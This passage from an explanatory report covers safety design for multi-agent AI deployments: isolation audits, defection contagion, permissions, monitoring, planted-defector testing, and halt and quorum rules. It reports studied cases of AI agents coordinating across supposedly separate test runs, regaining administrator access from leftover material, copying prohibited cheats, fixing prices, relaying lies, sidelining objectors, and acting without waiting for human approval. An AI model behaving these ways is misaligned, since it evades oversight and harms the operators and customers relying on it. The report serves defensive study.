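An operator may believe its agents are separate when they are not. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues audited 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, use browsers or operate desktop computers. In these setups, agents work side by side on separate tests and are supposed to have no contact.

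Several of the setups run each agent in its own container, a walled-off space for running programs on a shared machine. Whether containers keep agents apart depends on the network settings. Under the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, two containers joined the same network, and one could read a random marker that the auditors had placed in the other. Under the defaults of Harbor, a testing framework, each run had its own network and the same attempt failed. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked this access in mini-SWE-agent, and the container could still run programs.

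The auditors supplied the other container's address and used no language model, so they showed that a path existed but not that agents would find it. In another setup, two attempts at the same task shared a workspace while a program scored them, so one could overwrite the other's results regardless of the network setup.

Operators can run the same kind of check on their own systems by placing a fresh marker in one run and looking for it in the others. This includes later runs, because files can outlast the agent that wrote them. Websites outside the system need checking too. Anderson notes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

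Agents often need to install software or read documentation, so cutting off the network entirely would hamper their work. A read-only copy of approved software would meet much of that need, and agents could not use it to post messages to each other, as they did with OpenAI's repository in July.

### Why extra links can help and hurt

Designers link some agents deliberately, and more links can make a group more reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that resilience to random faults generally rises with the number of agents and links, but not in every case. In groups of 20 agents that they had optimised for general-knowledge questions, resilience was 0.82 with 20 links, 0.85 with 40 and 0.84 with 60. In groups of ten working on mathematics, it stayed at about 0.81 with 10, 20 or 30 links. The arrangement of the links also mattered. Their optimised design for ten agents and ten links gave every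 agent the same number of links, so the group had no hub that could fail.

The calculation changes when a defector can persuade other agents to join it. Suppose each agent asks some colleagues a yes-or-no question and accepts the majority's answer. Each colleague is independently wrong 20% of the time. Suppose instead that one colleague is a defector, and each agent that hears from it has a 20% chance of joining it. The table compares the two cases.

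| Colleagues each agent is linked to | Chance that random errors mislead the majority | Reproduction number of the defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3% | 1.4 |
| 19 | 0.2% | 3.8 |

Extra links protect against random errors because the errors are independent and correct answers outnumber them. But a defector does not need a majority if an agent will copy a useful shortcut from a single colleague. Each extra link gives the defector another chance to recruit, and each recruit then has the same number of links. Zhou and colleagues did not test a persuasive defector, so the last column is only a calculation from the contagion model. The calculation also leaves out honest warnings, which travel over the same links.

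An operator can get much of the benefit of using several agents, without the risk that a defector will persuade the others, by having the agents send their answers to a program instead of to one another. Seven reviewers that vote separately still outvote random errors, and none of them has to read a defector's arguments.

The shape of the network can matter as much as the number of links, but its effect is hard to predict. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to groups of agents arranged in a star, where a coordinator handles all messages; a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next; or a mesh, where all agents communicate as peers. The table shows how often agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed the harmful task.

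| Arrangement | Using a web browser | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% |

The star was the most dangerous arrangement for browser tasks and the safest for code. The mesh was the safest for browser tasks, possibly because every agent could see the whole request and refuse it. However, it completed only 81% of legitimate browser tasks, compared with 95–98% for the other two arrangements. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks and completed none of the harmful coding tasks.

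In these tests, a user made the harmful request, and all the agents were following instructions. The results are still relevant to a defecting coordinator, which can also split a harmful job into pieces and give them to loyal agents. But the results do not show which arrangement would best contain a defecting worker.

### What each agent may change

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), argues that system boundaries should enforce safety so that it does not depend on prompts alone. One such boundary is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. For example, a worker in the 20-agent company can test its code on a copy of the customer database filled with invented customers. A worker that defects can then destroy only the copy. However, some faults appear only with real data,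 so the company will discover them later.

Temporary permissions can cover exceptions, but granting them takes staff time. If each of the 12 workers needs an extra permission twice a day and each request takes five minutes, staff spend two hours a day reviewing requests. A program could approve routine requests immediately, but it would also approve a defector's routine requests.

Permissions also need checking when one agent takes over another's work. Because agents so often finished the harmful jobs they inherited, Wu and colleagues recommend checking every consequential action against current permissions, whatever an earlier agent planned. Confirming who sent the work is not enough, because a known agent may have defected. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested this defence.

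Dividing permissions too finely can make a system less safe if each agent can no longer see the purpose of its work. On the browser tasks, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of harmful requests. When Hagag and colleagues divided its tools among specialists, the rate rose to 38% with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four. The specialists received separate instructions and refused less often at the planning stage. On the coding tasks, however, moving from two specialists to four reduced the rate from 25.6% to 17.5%.

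A reasonable response is to give each agent few permissions but show it the original request. Showing each agent everything the others have done is less promising, because full shared memory made the system safer in only one of the six combinations of task and network that Hagag and colleagues tested.

### What enters the shared record

The simplest way to limit the harm from a bad note is to reduce how many agents read it. If the company's workers keep a separate record for each team of four, a note reaches three colleagues instead of 19. The teams will sometimes repeat work because they cannot see one another's discoveries.

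The company can also restrict what goes into the record that everyone reads. For example, it could accept only approved code and entries with fixed fields, such as a file name, a version number and a test result. This would stop a worker from using the record to tell everyone to skip the tests, but also from reporting a broken test, so honest warnings need a separate channel. The company should probably keep rejected code out altogether, since Vaid's agents copied even cheats that were labelled "rejected".

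Software can also monitor a system for signs of spreading trouble. *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports results for an earlier tool, G-Safeguard, which looks for unusual patterns in the network of messages. In a test with misleading answers to commonsense questions, it cut the share of GPT-4o-mini agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly from 59.3% to 31.7%, and raised the share of majority answers that were right from 41.7% to 68.3%. Nearly a third of the agents still went wrong, so an operator should not rely on such a tool alone. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory, separating permissions and monitoring the network may hold up better than general filtering of prompts.

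### How results are checked

When a program can test a result directly, the operator should use that test, because it doesn't depend on how many agents are loyal. Other tasks, such as summarising a customer's complaint, have no such test. Several agents can do the same task separately, but a program can't simply count matching answers, because two good summaries will rarely use the same words.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose choosing the answer closest in meaning to a large enough group of the others. Their method, SecMAS, represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. For example, three loyal agents' answers might have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, two defectors' answers 0.95 to each other, and a loyal answer 0.3 to a defector's. If the program compares each answer only with its nearest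 match, a defector wins with 0.95. If it averages the two nearest matches, the loyal answers score 0.9 and the defectors' only 0.625.

SecMAS needs a loyal majority, and its comparison group has to be too large for the defectors to fill by themselves. It withstood every attack in its creators' tests, including attacks designed to defeat it. However, the operator has to pay for several agents to do each task. The method also favours the most typical answer, so it can reject the one agent that has noticed a real problem, and it cannot correct a mistake that most agents share.

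Checking each action separately can also fail when agents work together. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared several defences using *ORBIT*, a framework for testing groups of agents. The two defences that judged each action as it happened lowered a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points on a set of coding tasks, but gave no measurable protection against agents that worked together. A plausible reason is that each agent's part of a joint plan can look harmless by itself.

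The Challenger and Inspector described earlier can catch some of what other checks miss.

### How varied the models are

The research organisation Gradient Institute (2025) lists "monoculture collapse" and "conformity bias" as separate ways a multi-agent system can fail. Using different models makes a shared failure less likely, but the agents may still follow one another unless they vote separately.

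Using several model families can make the company's reviews worse if some of the models are weaker. Suppose a capable reviewer misses a bad change 20% of the time, and each model family also has a 1% chance of a shared failure that makes all its reviewers miss the change. If all seven reviewers come from one family, a bad change has about a 1.5% chance of getting the five approvals it needs. With four equally good families that fail independently and supply at most two reviewers each, the chance falls to about 0.7%. But if two of those families are weaker, and their four reviewers miss 30% of bad changes, the chance rises to about 1.7%, slightly higher than with the single family.

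The company should therefore measure each model's miss rate before adding it to the panel. If the additional models are much weaker, it may do better to improve the shared instructions or add a check that doesn't use a language model.

### How shared memory is restored

Deleting the notes a defector wrote does not undo the effects of those notes, because loyal agents may already have used them in their own work. Jing and colleagues note that restoring an earlier state becomes much harder once agents share memory, and that a failure is difficult to contain without knowing which agent and message caused it. They give little detail on how to repair a shared record, but the basic steps can be worked out from how corruption spreads.

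The operator first has to stop the affected agents from writing, or they may put the bad material back from their own working memory. Next it identifies the first bad entry and everything that may depend on it. This requires a log that agents cannot alter, showing who wrote each entry and which entries each agent had read. The operator then restores a copy from before the first bad entry, adds back later work that passes a fresh check, and restarts the affected agents without their old notes. It must also cancel any passwords or permissions that the agents created in the meantime. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access on July 19 with material that earlier agents had left behind.

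Smaller shared records leave far fewer notes to check after a bad one is found. Suppose each agent in the company writes ten notes a day, and staff discover a bad note two days after it was written. If all 20 agents share one record and read it constantly, nearly all of the 400 notes written in those two days are suspect. If the bad note stayed in the record of one four-worker team, only about 80 are. Checking only the notes that cite the bad one would shorten the list further, but could miss an agent that followed the note without mentioning it.

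Frequent copies limit how much good work the company loses, but the company has to keep them long enough. If it stores only the last 24 hourly copies and staff discover a bad note two days after it was written, every copy will contain the note.

### What suspicion costs

Operators can also make the agents harder to recruit. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. They sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion, then watched whether the instruction spread. They did 36 runs for each model and defence. The five models were all OpenAI models from before 2025, so the results are dated.

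Some agents received general safety instructions either to beware of suspicious messages or to actively stop them from spreading. Others received what Peigné and colleagues call a memory vaccine, a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. In the active version, the agent also remembered warning other agents. A separate test measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

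| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to stop the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

All four defences reduced the number of explosions on average, but only the instructions made agents much less cooperative, which is the drawback the paper's title refers to. The results also varied widely between models. With the instruction to stop the spread, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 became less safe under the same instruction, and its share of runs without an explosion fell from 86.1% to 66.7%.

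Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues did not measure whether the laboratory still did its research. The loss could still matter in the 20-agent company, where a warning about a broken test is also unusual. If the company measured only how well a defence stopped attacks, it would not notice that its workers had begun to ignore such warnings.

### Testing with planted defectors

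To find out whether a design works, an operator can plant defectors in a copy of the system that has no access to real customers or services. A useful test has these steps:

1. Use fresh markers to confirm that the test runs cannot reach one another, and start each run with a clean record.
2. Run the system without defectors to measure how often it fails anyway, how many agents defect unprompted, and how much ordinary work it completes.
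3. Plant one defector, then two, then three, and vary their roles and their positions in the network.
4. Use a saboteur that knows the system's rules and adapts when an attempt fails.
5. Repeat some of the runs with the messages and shared records cut off.
6. Measure direct damage, failed decisions and recruitment separately, along with the ordinary work completed.

Testing against a weak saboteur can make a poor defence look good. Wang and colleagues found that malicious answers refined through repeated trials consistently did more harm than simpler ones, and that some common ways of combining answers failed every time.

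Cutting the links between agents helps to separate recruitment from defection that would have happened anyway. Suppose that, without a planted defector, an average of 0.8 agents defect when they work alone and 1.2 when they can communicate. With a planted defector and the links open, 5.0 of the other agents defect. The planted defector then accounts for 3.8 of them, and 0.4 of the remaining 1.2 depend on contact among the other agents. Testers can measure the planted defector's direct damage with the links cut, because it still has its own permissions, but they still need to test joint decisions with the links open.

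ORBIT's scores cover only some of these measures. It gives each agent 0 if it refused an attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps and 1 if it carried them out. The average over all the agents measures spread, and the attack counts as successful if any agent scores 1. The three invented cases in the earlier table would have spread scores of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.6, and all would count as successful attacks. The wiped database would score lowest despite doing the most damage, so an operator also needs to record losses and failed decisions. ORBIT separately reports how much ordinary work a defence prevents, which would have exposed the problem with the safety instructions in the chemistry laboratory.

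### How many runs are enough

Agents in one network influence one another, so each run of the whole network counts as one observation. Running the 20-agent company 84 times involves 1,680 agents but gives only 84 independent results. One early defection can spread to most of a network, and 20 agents that fail for that reason are not 20 separate pieces of evidence. Vaid's experiment on the first problem likewise gave few independent results, because its thousands of agents belonged to only a few networks.

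A clean result can also leave considerable risk. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave open is the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Wu and colleagues use this formula to show how little 20 clean runs can rule out.

| Independent runs with no failures | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
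|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Counting the 1,680 agents as independent would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.18% instead of 3.5%, making the system look about 20 times safer than the evidence supports. Allowing for up to one failure raises the number of runs needed to rule out a rate above 1% to 473, and the operator should decide on that allowance before seeing the results. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because if each run represents a week of work, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 41%.

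Comparing two designs requires enough runs to detect the difference that matters. If 4% of decisions fail without defectors and 30% fail with two, about 30 one-decision runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an increase from 4% to 8% takes about 550 runs of each kind.

Testing every placement this thoroughly would take 4,485 runs, because one to three defectors can occupy the company's three roles in 15 combinations and each combination needs 299 runs. The company could start with a few dozen runs per combination, then do 299 new runs on each of the most harmful ones. It should leave the earlier runs out of the final estimate, because it chose those combinations partly for their bad results. Even 299 clean runs provide no evidence about how the system would handle a cleverer saboteur or an untested combination.

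### The 20-agent company, redesigned

The redesigned company keeps its coordinator, 12 workers and seven reviewers but limits what each can reach. The workers form three teams of four, and each team has its own record for notes and unfinished code. Only approved code and entries with fixed fields go into the company-wide record. A separate channel carries warnings to human staff, who pass on the ones they confirm.

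| Change | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Team records replace the single record for notes | A note reaches 3 agents instead of 19 | Teams repeat some of one another's work |
| Workers use a copy of the database with invented customers | A worker can no longer wipe the real data | Some faults appear only after release |
| The customer's request goes directly to workers and reviewers | They can notice when the coordinator changes the task | More reading, and malicious text in a request reaches more agents |
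| Reviewers vote separately, and a program counts the votes | Defectors cannot sway colleagues or send them different votes | Reviewers cannot help one another to spot flaws |
| Reviewers come from four equally good model families | A bad change passes about 0.7% of the time instead of 1.5% | Staff must test and maintain four models |
| Staff keep hourly copies and a log of what each agent read | After two days, about 80 notes need checking instead of 400 | Storage, and some lost work after each repair |

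With an adoption rate of 10%, the smaller teams lower the reproduction number of a bad note from 1.9 to 0.3. A more tempting shortcut may still spread within a team. If an accepted cheat raised cheating among three teammates by 52 percentage points, as it did among Vaid's gpt-5.6-luna agents, its reproduction number would start at about 1.6, and the whole team might follow. The defection would then stop at four workers, or 20% of the agents, as long as the reviewers kept the cheat out of the company-wide record. In the original design, a similar note led 12 workers to skip their tests.

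Three defecting reviewers can still block every release, because the quorum remains five. The coordinator is the largest single risk. It can no longer hide the original request, but it can still stop all new work by assigning nothing. A second coordinator could take over if the first stopped assigning work, though it would be another powerful agent to test. The company should therefore begin its planted-defector tests with the coordinator. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes a model, a role or a link, since Hagag and colleagues found that even small changes to a system's structure can greatly affect its safety.

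## Deciding who may stop, overrule and report

The redesigned company can keep many defections local, but its design does not specify who may act when one occurs. If a reviewer stalls, someone has to decide whether to go on without it. If a worker notices that the coordinator has changed a customer's request, it needs to be able to report the change to someone other than the coordinator. Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents handle such situations badly when nobody has assigned these roles in advance.

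### Who may stop what

Halting a deployment usually does less harm than letting a defector continue, so the power to halt should be easy to use. Suppose only the head of engineering may halt the 20 agents, and nobody can reach her from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning. At 500 decisions a week each, the agents make about 3,750 decisions in those 63 hours. The company can avoid this by always having an employee on duty who may halt everything.

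Giving every agent the power to halt the deployment would be risky. If each of 20 agents independently has a 1% chance per week of halting it by mistake, the company will lose work in about 18% of weeks. A single defector could also keep the deployment halted. An agent should therefore be able to pause its own work and ask staff to pause another agent, but not pause another agent directly.

The rule for restarting agents should be stricter than the rule for halting them, because a hasty restart may put the defector back to work. The company could let one employee halt the agents but require two to restart them. Staff should halt the agents by revoking their permissions externally, so that the halt works whether or not the agents cooperate. The halt also has to cover enough agents, because if staff halt only the coordinator, the 12 workers will carry on with whatever it last assigned.

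Shared servers need a human owner for similar reasons. In Anthropic's conflict over a shared server, nobody had decided whose version of the program should run. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents asked a human to intervene. An owner could have chosen the version at the start and kept the administrator rights.

### When one member stalls

Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, tested what a single stalling agent can do to a group. A professor's agent had to arrange a 30-minute staff meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants, who had few free times in common. One assistant's agent defected by repeatedly making excuses for why its owner could not attend, though it answered every message promptly.

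The table shows how often the agents booked the meeting when they shared a group chat. In the mixed groups, one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.4.

| Assistants | All GPT-5.4, no staller | All GPT-5.4, one staller | Mixed, no staller | Mixed, one staller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| 5 | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

Each figure without a staller comes from only ten runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. The honest agents often failed in these runs too, partly because they replied at the same time and didn't address what the others had said.

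Chugh and colleagues attribute the damage to the task's failure to specify how many people were enough to hold the meeting or who could postpone it. In the GPT-5.4 groups, the professor's agent often booked a time with the assistants who were free, then cancelled when the staller objected. In the mixed groups, it often booked nothing while waiting for the professor to decide. In the successful runs, the agent booked a time first and then asked the professor whether to postpone.

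The other agents could not tell the staller's excuses from the real conflicts of a busy assistant, so the group needed a rule that gave a good result in either case, such as "hold the meeting if four of the five can attend, and only the professor may postpone it". A deadline would not have solved this problem, because the staller kept replying.

The 20-agent company already has a quorum of five reviewers, but three reviewers can still block every release by stalling. If the company instead counted only the votes that arrived before a deadline and followed the majority, two defectors could approve a forbidden release by delaying four loyal reviewers and outvoting the one left. It would be safer to keep requiring five approvals but let the employee on duty give one of them after reading the objections.

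| Rule | Defectors needed to block every release | What a forbidden release needs if the loyal reviewers reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Five of seven reviewers | 3 | 5 defectors |
| Four of seven reviewers | 4 | 4 defectors |
| Five approvals, one of which may come from staff | 4 | 5 defectors, or 4 and a deceived employee |

The staff vote makes blocking as hard as a lower quorum would, but four defecting reviewers still need an employee's approval. It takes staff time, and it protects little if the employee approves whatever is late.

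The company also has to decide what happens when no quorum forms. For an ordinary release, the old version can stay in use. For an urgent security repair, keeping the old version may be the more dangerous choice, so the rules should name an employee who can approve the repair alone and must send it for full review afterwards.

### Who may overrule an earlier decision

Agents also deferred to other agents that had no authority over them. In another test by Chugh and colleagues, one agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled, which would free the time for a new meeting. The lie worked in every run in which both agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% or 30% of runs with a mixed pair, depending on which model lied. The gap between the pairs may overstate the difference between the models, because the researchers had refined their prompts on GPT-5.4. Some agents moved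 the appointment even after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation.

The agent that passed on the lie may have been loyal. The models refused direct requests to deceive, but they relayed the falsehood if their owner stated it as a fact. Checking whether a message comes from a loyal agent is therefore not enough. In the 20-agent company, a worker may sincerely report that a manager has lifted the ban on changing the login code. The other workers should act on this report only if the change appears in a list of current rules that staff control and agents can read but not edit.

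### When colleagues leave the objector out

An agent's objection may have no effect even when nobody tries to silence it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents running on the same model. No agent in the main comparison was instructed to behave badly.

Ten of the 12 tasks asked a simulated consultancy for a business plan, such as one to increase a bank's profits from loans, in a situation where US authorities had taken enforcement action against real companies. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents that approved one another's work. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The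 other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of false articles recommended or of sepsis cases missed. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives the team's score minus the single agent's.

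| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +55.0 | −48.3 | −4.5 |
| News recommendations | +8.7 | −14.2 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis treatment | +16.3 | −15.4 | −0.7 |

Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. But 78% of the consultancy gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average score of 38 out of 100 and the single agents' proposals 72.

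Shen and colleagues trace the gap to two habits. When a manager split up a task, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the messages and then stopped writing to them. The final author therefore heard mainly from agents that had gone along with the plan.

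In the programming team, one agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had already written a better, more balanced method, but it approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers in general tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

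With the newer model, the gap nearly closed on two kinds of task and stayed the same on the third. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Sonnet 4 also showed large gaps. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini did not, but that was not necessarily a good sign, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send or format their emails correctly. The tasks were designed to set profit against ethics, so the figures do not measure how often teams go wrong in ordinary work.

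Rearranging the team may not help much. Across 90 randomly generated consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the gap did not depend strongly on structure, and Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review failed to close it. An objection therefore needs to reach someone outside the group doing the work. In the 20-agent company, an employee would need to receive it directly, because a coordinator trying to finish the task could drop the objector from the discussion, as the consultants did.

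### When the group has the answer but does not use it

Colleagues can also overlook a fact that would change their decision. In Anthropic's earlier test, which researchers call a hidden-profile task, each group of four had all the facts it needed between its members. The groups chose the better of two options 17% to 36% of the time, except those using Mythos 5, which did so about 85% of the time. Four agents voting at random would reach a majority for the better option 31% of the time, since a two-two tie is not a majority. The weakest groups did worse than that, so discussion did not correct for the misleading facts their members had in common.

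Anthropic compares this with research on human groups, whose members either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once a consensus forms. The company can have each reviewer write down its findings before seeing the others' views, so that facts known to only one reviewer come out. It can also require an answer to every written objection before a release, so that a fact isn't dropped once most reviewers agree.

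### Trusting the group without following it into defection

These remedies seem to conflict with the need to stop defection from spreading. An agent that defers to its colleagues is easier to recruit into a defection, and it may approve a bad plan, as the ranking agent did. But Anthropic warns that making agents more suspicious would make them worse at using what a lone colleague knows.

Checking whether the claim is true avoids much of this trade-off. Suppose a lone reviewer objects to 100 releases in a year and is right in 10 cases. If the company always follows the majority, it ships 10 bad releases, and if it always follows the reviewer, it blocks 90 good ones. If a 15-minute test can settle each objection, the company can avoid both errors with 25 hours of testing.

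The company's rules can let colleagues make an agent more careful but never less careful. Under such rules, a colleague's warning is a reason to run a test or wait for an answer, but an agent may never break a rule because one colleague, or even a majority, has done so. Since a lone objector can then cause a delay, a defector could raise objections to stall the work. The company can limit this harm by requiring each objection to name a flaw that someone can check, and by having staff investigate any reviewer whose objections repeatedly fail that check.

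A written rule like this will not be enough by itself. Vaid's agents copied cheats that their instructions prohibited, so the permissions and the counting program have to enforce as much of the rule as possible.

Trust can also depend on a colleague's record. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness, and that markets punish sellers who lose their reputation. Agents have few such safeguards, partly because their colleagues may not remember them. They could check the company's log to see how often each agent's past warnings were right, although a defector could build up a good record before exploiting it.

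### When agents that would wait alone act together

Rules about stopping also depend on whether agents will wait for a human decision. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee it, change it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives one reason an agent might choose this. In its model, the agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the agent off. If the agent is unsure whether the action would be harmful and trusts the person to judge well, waiting is its best choice, because the person will stop only the harmful actions.

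*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each wait when alone may not wait when together. In its simplest example, two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to the first system, which is always 0 if it switches itself off. The second system's position is the same in reverse.

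| First system's choice | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for a human | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The first system does better by waiting if the second is off (5 rather than 4) or also waits. But if the second system acts, the first gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both systems may therefore act without asking and get 3 each, although they would each get 6 if both waited. Once both are acting, neither can do better by being the only one to wait.

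The outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do. If the first system thinks the second will act with probability p and otherwise wait, acting is worth 3p + 4(1 − p) and waiting is worth 2p + 6(1 − p). Acting is better when p is above two-thirds. A defector known to act without approval can therefore give a loyal neighbour a reason to do the same, even without contacting it.

In this game, both systems can also settle on waiting, unlike in a later example where two agents each control an advertising campaign and one marketing manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget 40/60 between them. Each agent expects that, if run alone, its own campaign would gain 0.48 and the other would lose 0.48. If the other campaign were switched off, each agent would ask the manager, because it values asking at 0.49 and launching directly at 0.48. When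 both campaigns are possible, the only stable outcome is that both agents launch without asking.

The agents act because the manager in this model sometimes chooses badly. If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. If the manager always picked the best option, waiting would never be worse than acting.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, agents that would each wait when acting alone also wait when acting together, however many there are. But shared budgets and servers break this condition, because one agent's action changes the value of another's.

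Only 0.01 separates asking from launching in the example, although Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure under several other ways of combining the campaigns. Their model also assumes that the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and calculate their best choice exactly. Language models may not meet any of these assumptions, so the result identifies a possible failure but doesn't predict how often it will happen.

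Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, work out what an agent facing an adversary would have to believe about the game and about human judgement to keep asking for supervision. An operator cannot reliably give a language model such exact beliefs, but can more easily remove its option to act without asking. In the 20-agent company, a worker without permission to publish code has to wait for approval, whatever it expects the other workers to do.

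### When part of the system belongs to someone else

The company can impose these rules only on agents it controls. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the least amount of common governance that the operator can assume:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop the whole system.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and none can control all the agents alone.
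- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

Suppose the company's coordinator starts ordering software components from a supplier's agent. If that agent defects, the company can refuse its messages and stop using its components. But the company can't halt the agent or read its instructions, and it can warn the supplier's other customers only if it knows who they are.

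Some attacks look harmless from every position inside the system. Chugh and colleagues had five students' agents each ask a professor's agent about a different weekday, then combined the replies to reconstruct his week. Each request was plausible, and no agent was party to the others' conversations. In every run, the professor's agent revealed when he was free and named the events in his calendar, even when the attackers made mistakes putting the week together.

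Agents with different owners may also cooperate against outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they could write to one another privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. In that case, an owner who inspected only its own agent's messages would have found no agreement. If the owner's rules forbid price-fixing, its agent could defect and leave almost no trace in the owner's logs.

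Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a layer of software between agents that belong to different owners. It would sign every message, deliver group messages to everyone in the same order, and check incoming messages against the task's rules, including the quorum and who may postpone. Each agent would keep a signed record of its conversations for later investigation, and an institution could withdraw an offender's access.

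They have not tested this design, and they leave open who would write the rules and decide on penalties. Checking every message and having agents take turns would also slow the work. Even so, two companies could adopt parts of the design by contract. They could agree on which requests their agents may make, keep signed records, and each name a person who can stop its agents and will answer the other company within an hour. A shared investigator with access to both sets of records could notice patterns that neither company can see alone.

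In open environments there may be nobody to sign such a contract. The company can then only limit what its own agents accept and reveal, and require its own staff to approve any irreversible step.

### Rules for the 20-agent company

With these choices made, the company's rules could look like this.

| Situation | Rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One agent seems to be defecting | Any employee may pause it; other agents may only ask | Some loyal agents lose working time |
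| The cause is unknown or several agents are involved | The employee on duty may halt all 20; two employees must agree to restart | Someone must be on duty day and night |
| Fewer than five reviewers approve within 24 hours | The employee on duty reads the objections and may supply one approval | Four defectors and a deceived employee can approve a forbidden release |
| A reviewer names a flaw that someone can check | The release waits for a test, even if six reviewers approve | Defectors can cause short delays |
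| An agent says that a rule or task has changed | Nobody acts on it until staff update the official list | Real changes take effect more slowly |
| Agents disagree over a server or record | The employee who owns it decides, and no agent has administrator rights | Work stops if the owner is away without a deputy |
| An agent or employee suspects a defection | The report goes to the employee on duty, with a copy to someone outside the project | False reports take up staff time |
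| An outside company's agent misbehaves | The employee on duty cuts the connection and calls the named contact | Work that depends on the supplier stops |

A copy of each report should also go to someone outside the project, because the employee on duty may be under pressure to meet a deadline or may be the subject of the report. Agents also need to be told explicitly that reporting is part of their job, since in July some of OpenAI's agents treated it as outside their task. A report should lead to a check rather than an automatic suspension, because otherwise a defector could get loyal agents suspended by accusing them.

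If each of the 20 agents sends one mistaken report every two weeks and each report takes ten minutes to check, staff spend 100 minutes a week checking them. If each agent sends one a day, checking takes more than 23 hours a week, and staff will probably start to skim. The company should therefore count how many reports its employees read as well as how many arrive.

The planted-defector tests can cover these rules too. Testers can add a reviewer that always has an excuse, a worker that announces a false change of rules, and a loyal reviewer that is the only agent to know about a serious flaw. They should also order a halt at three in the morning and measure how long the last agent takes to lose its permissions.
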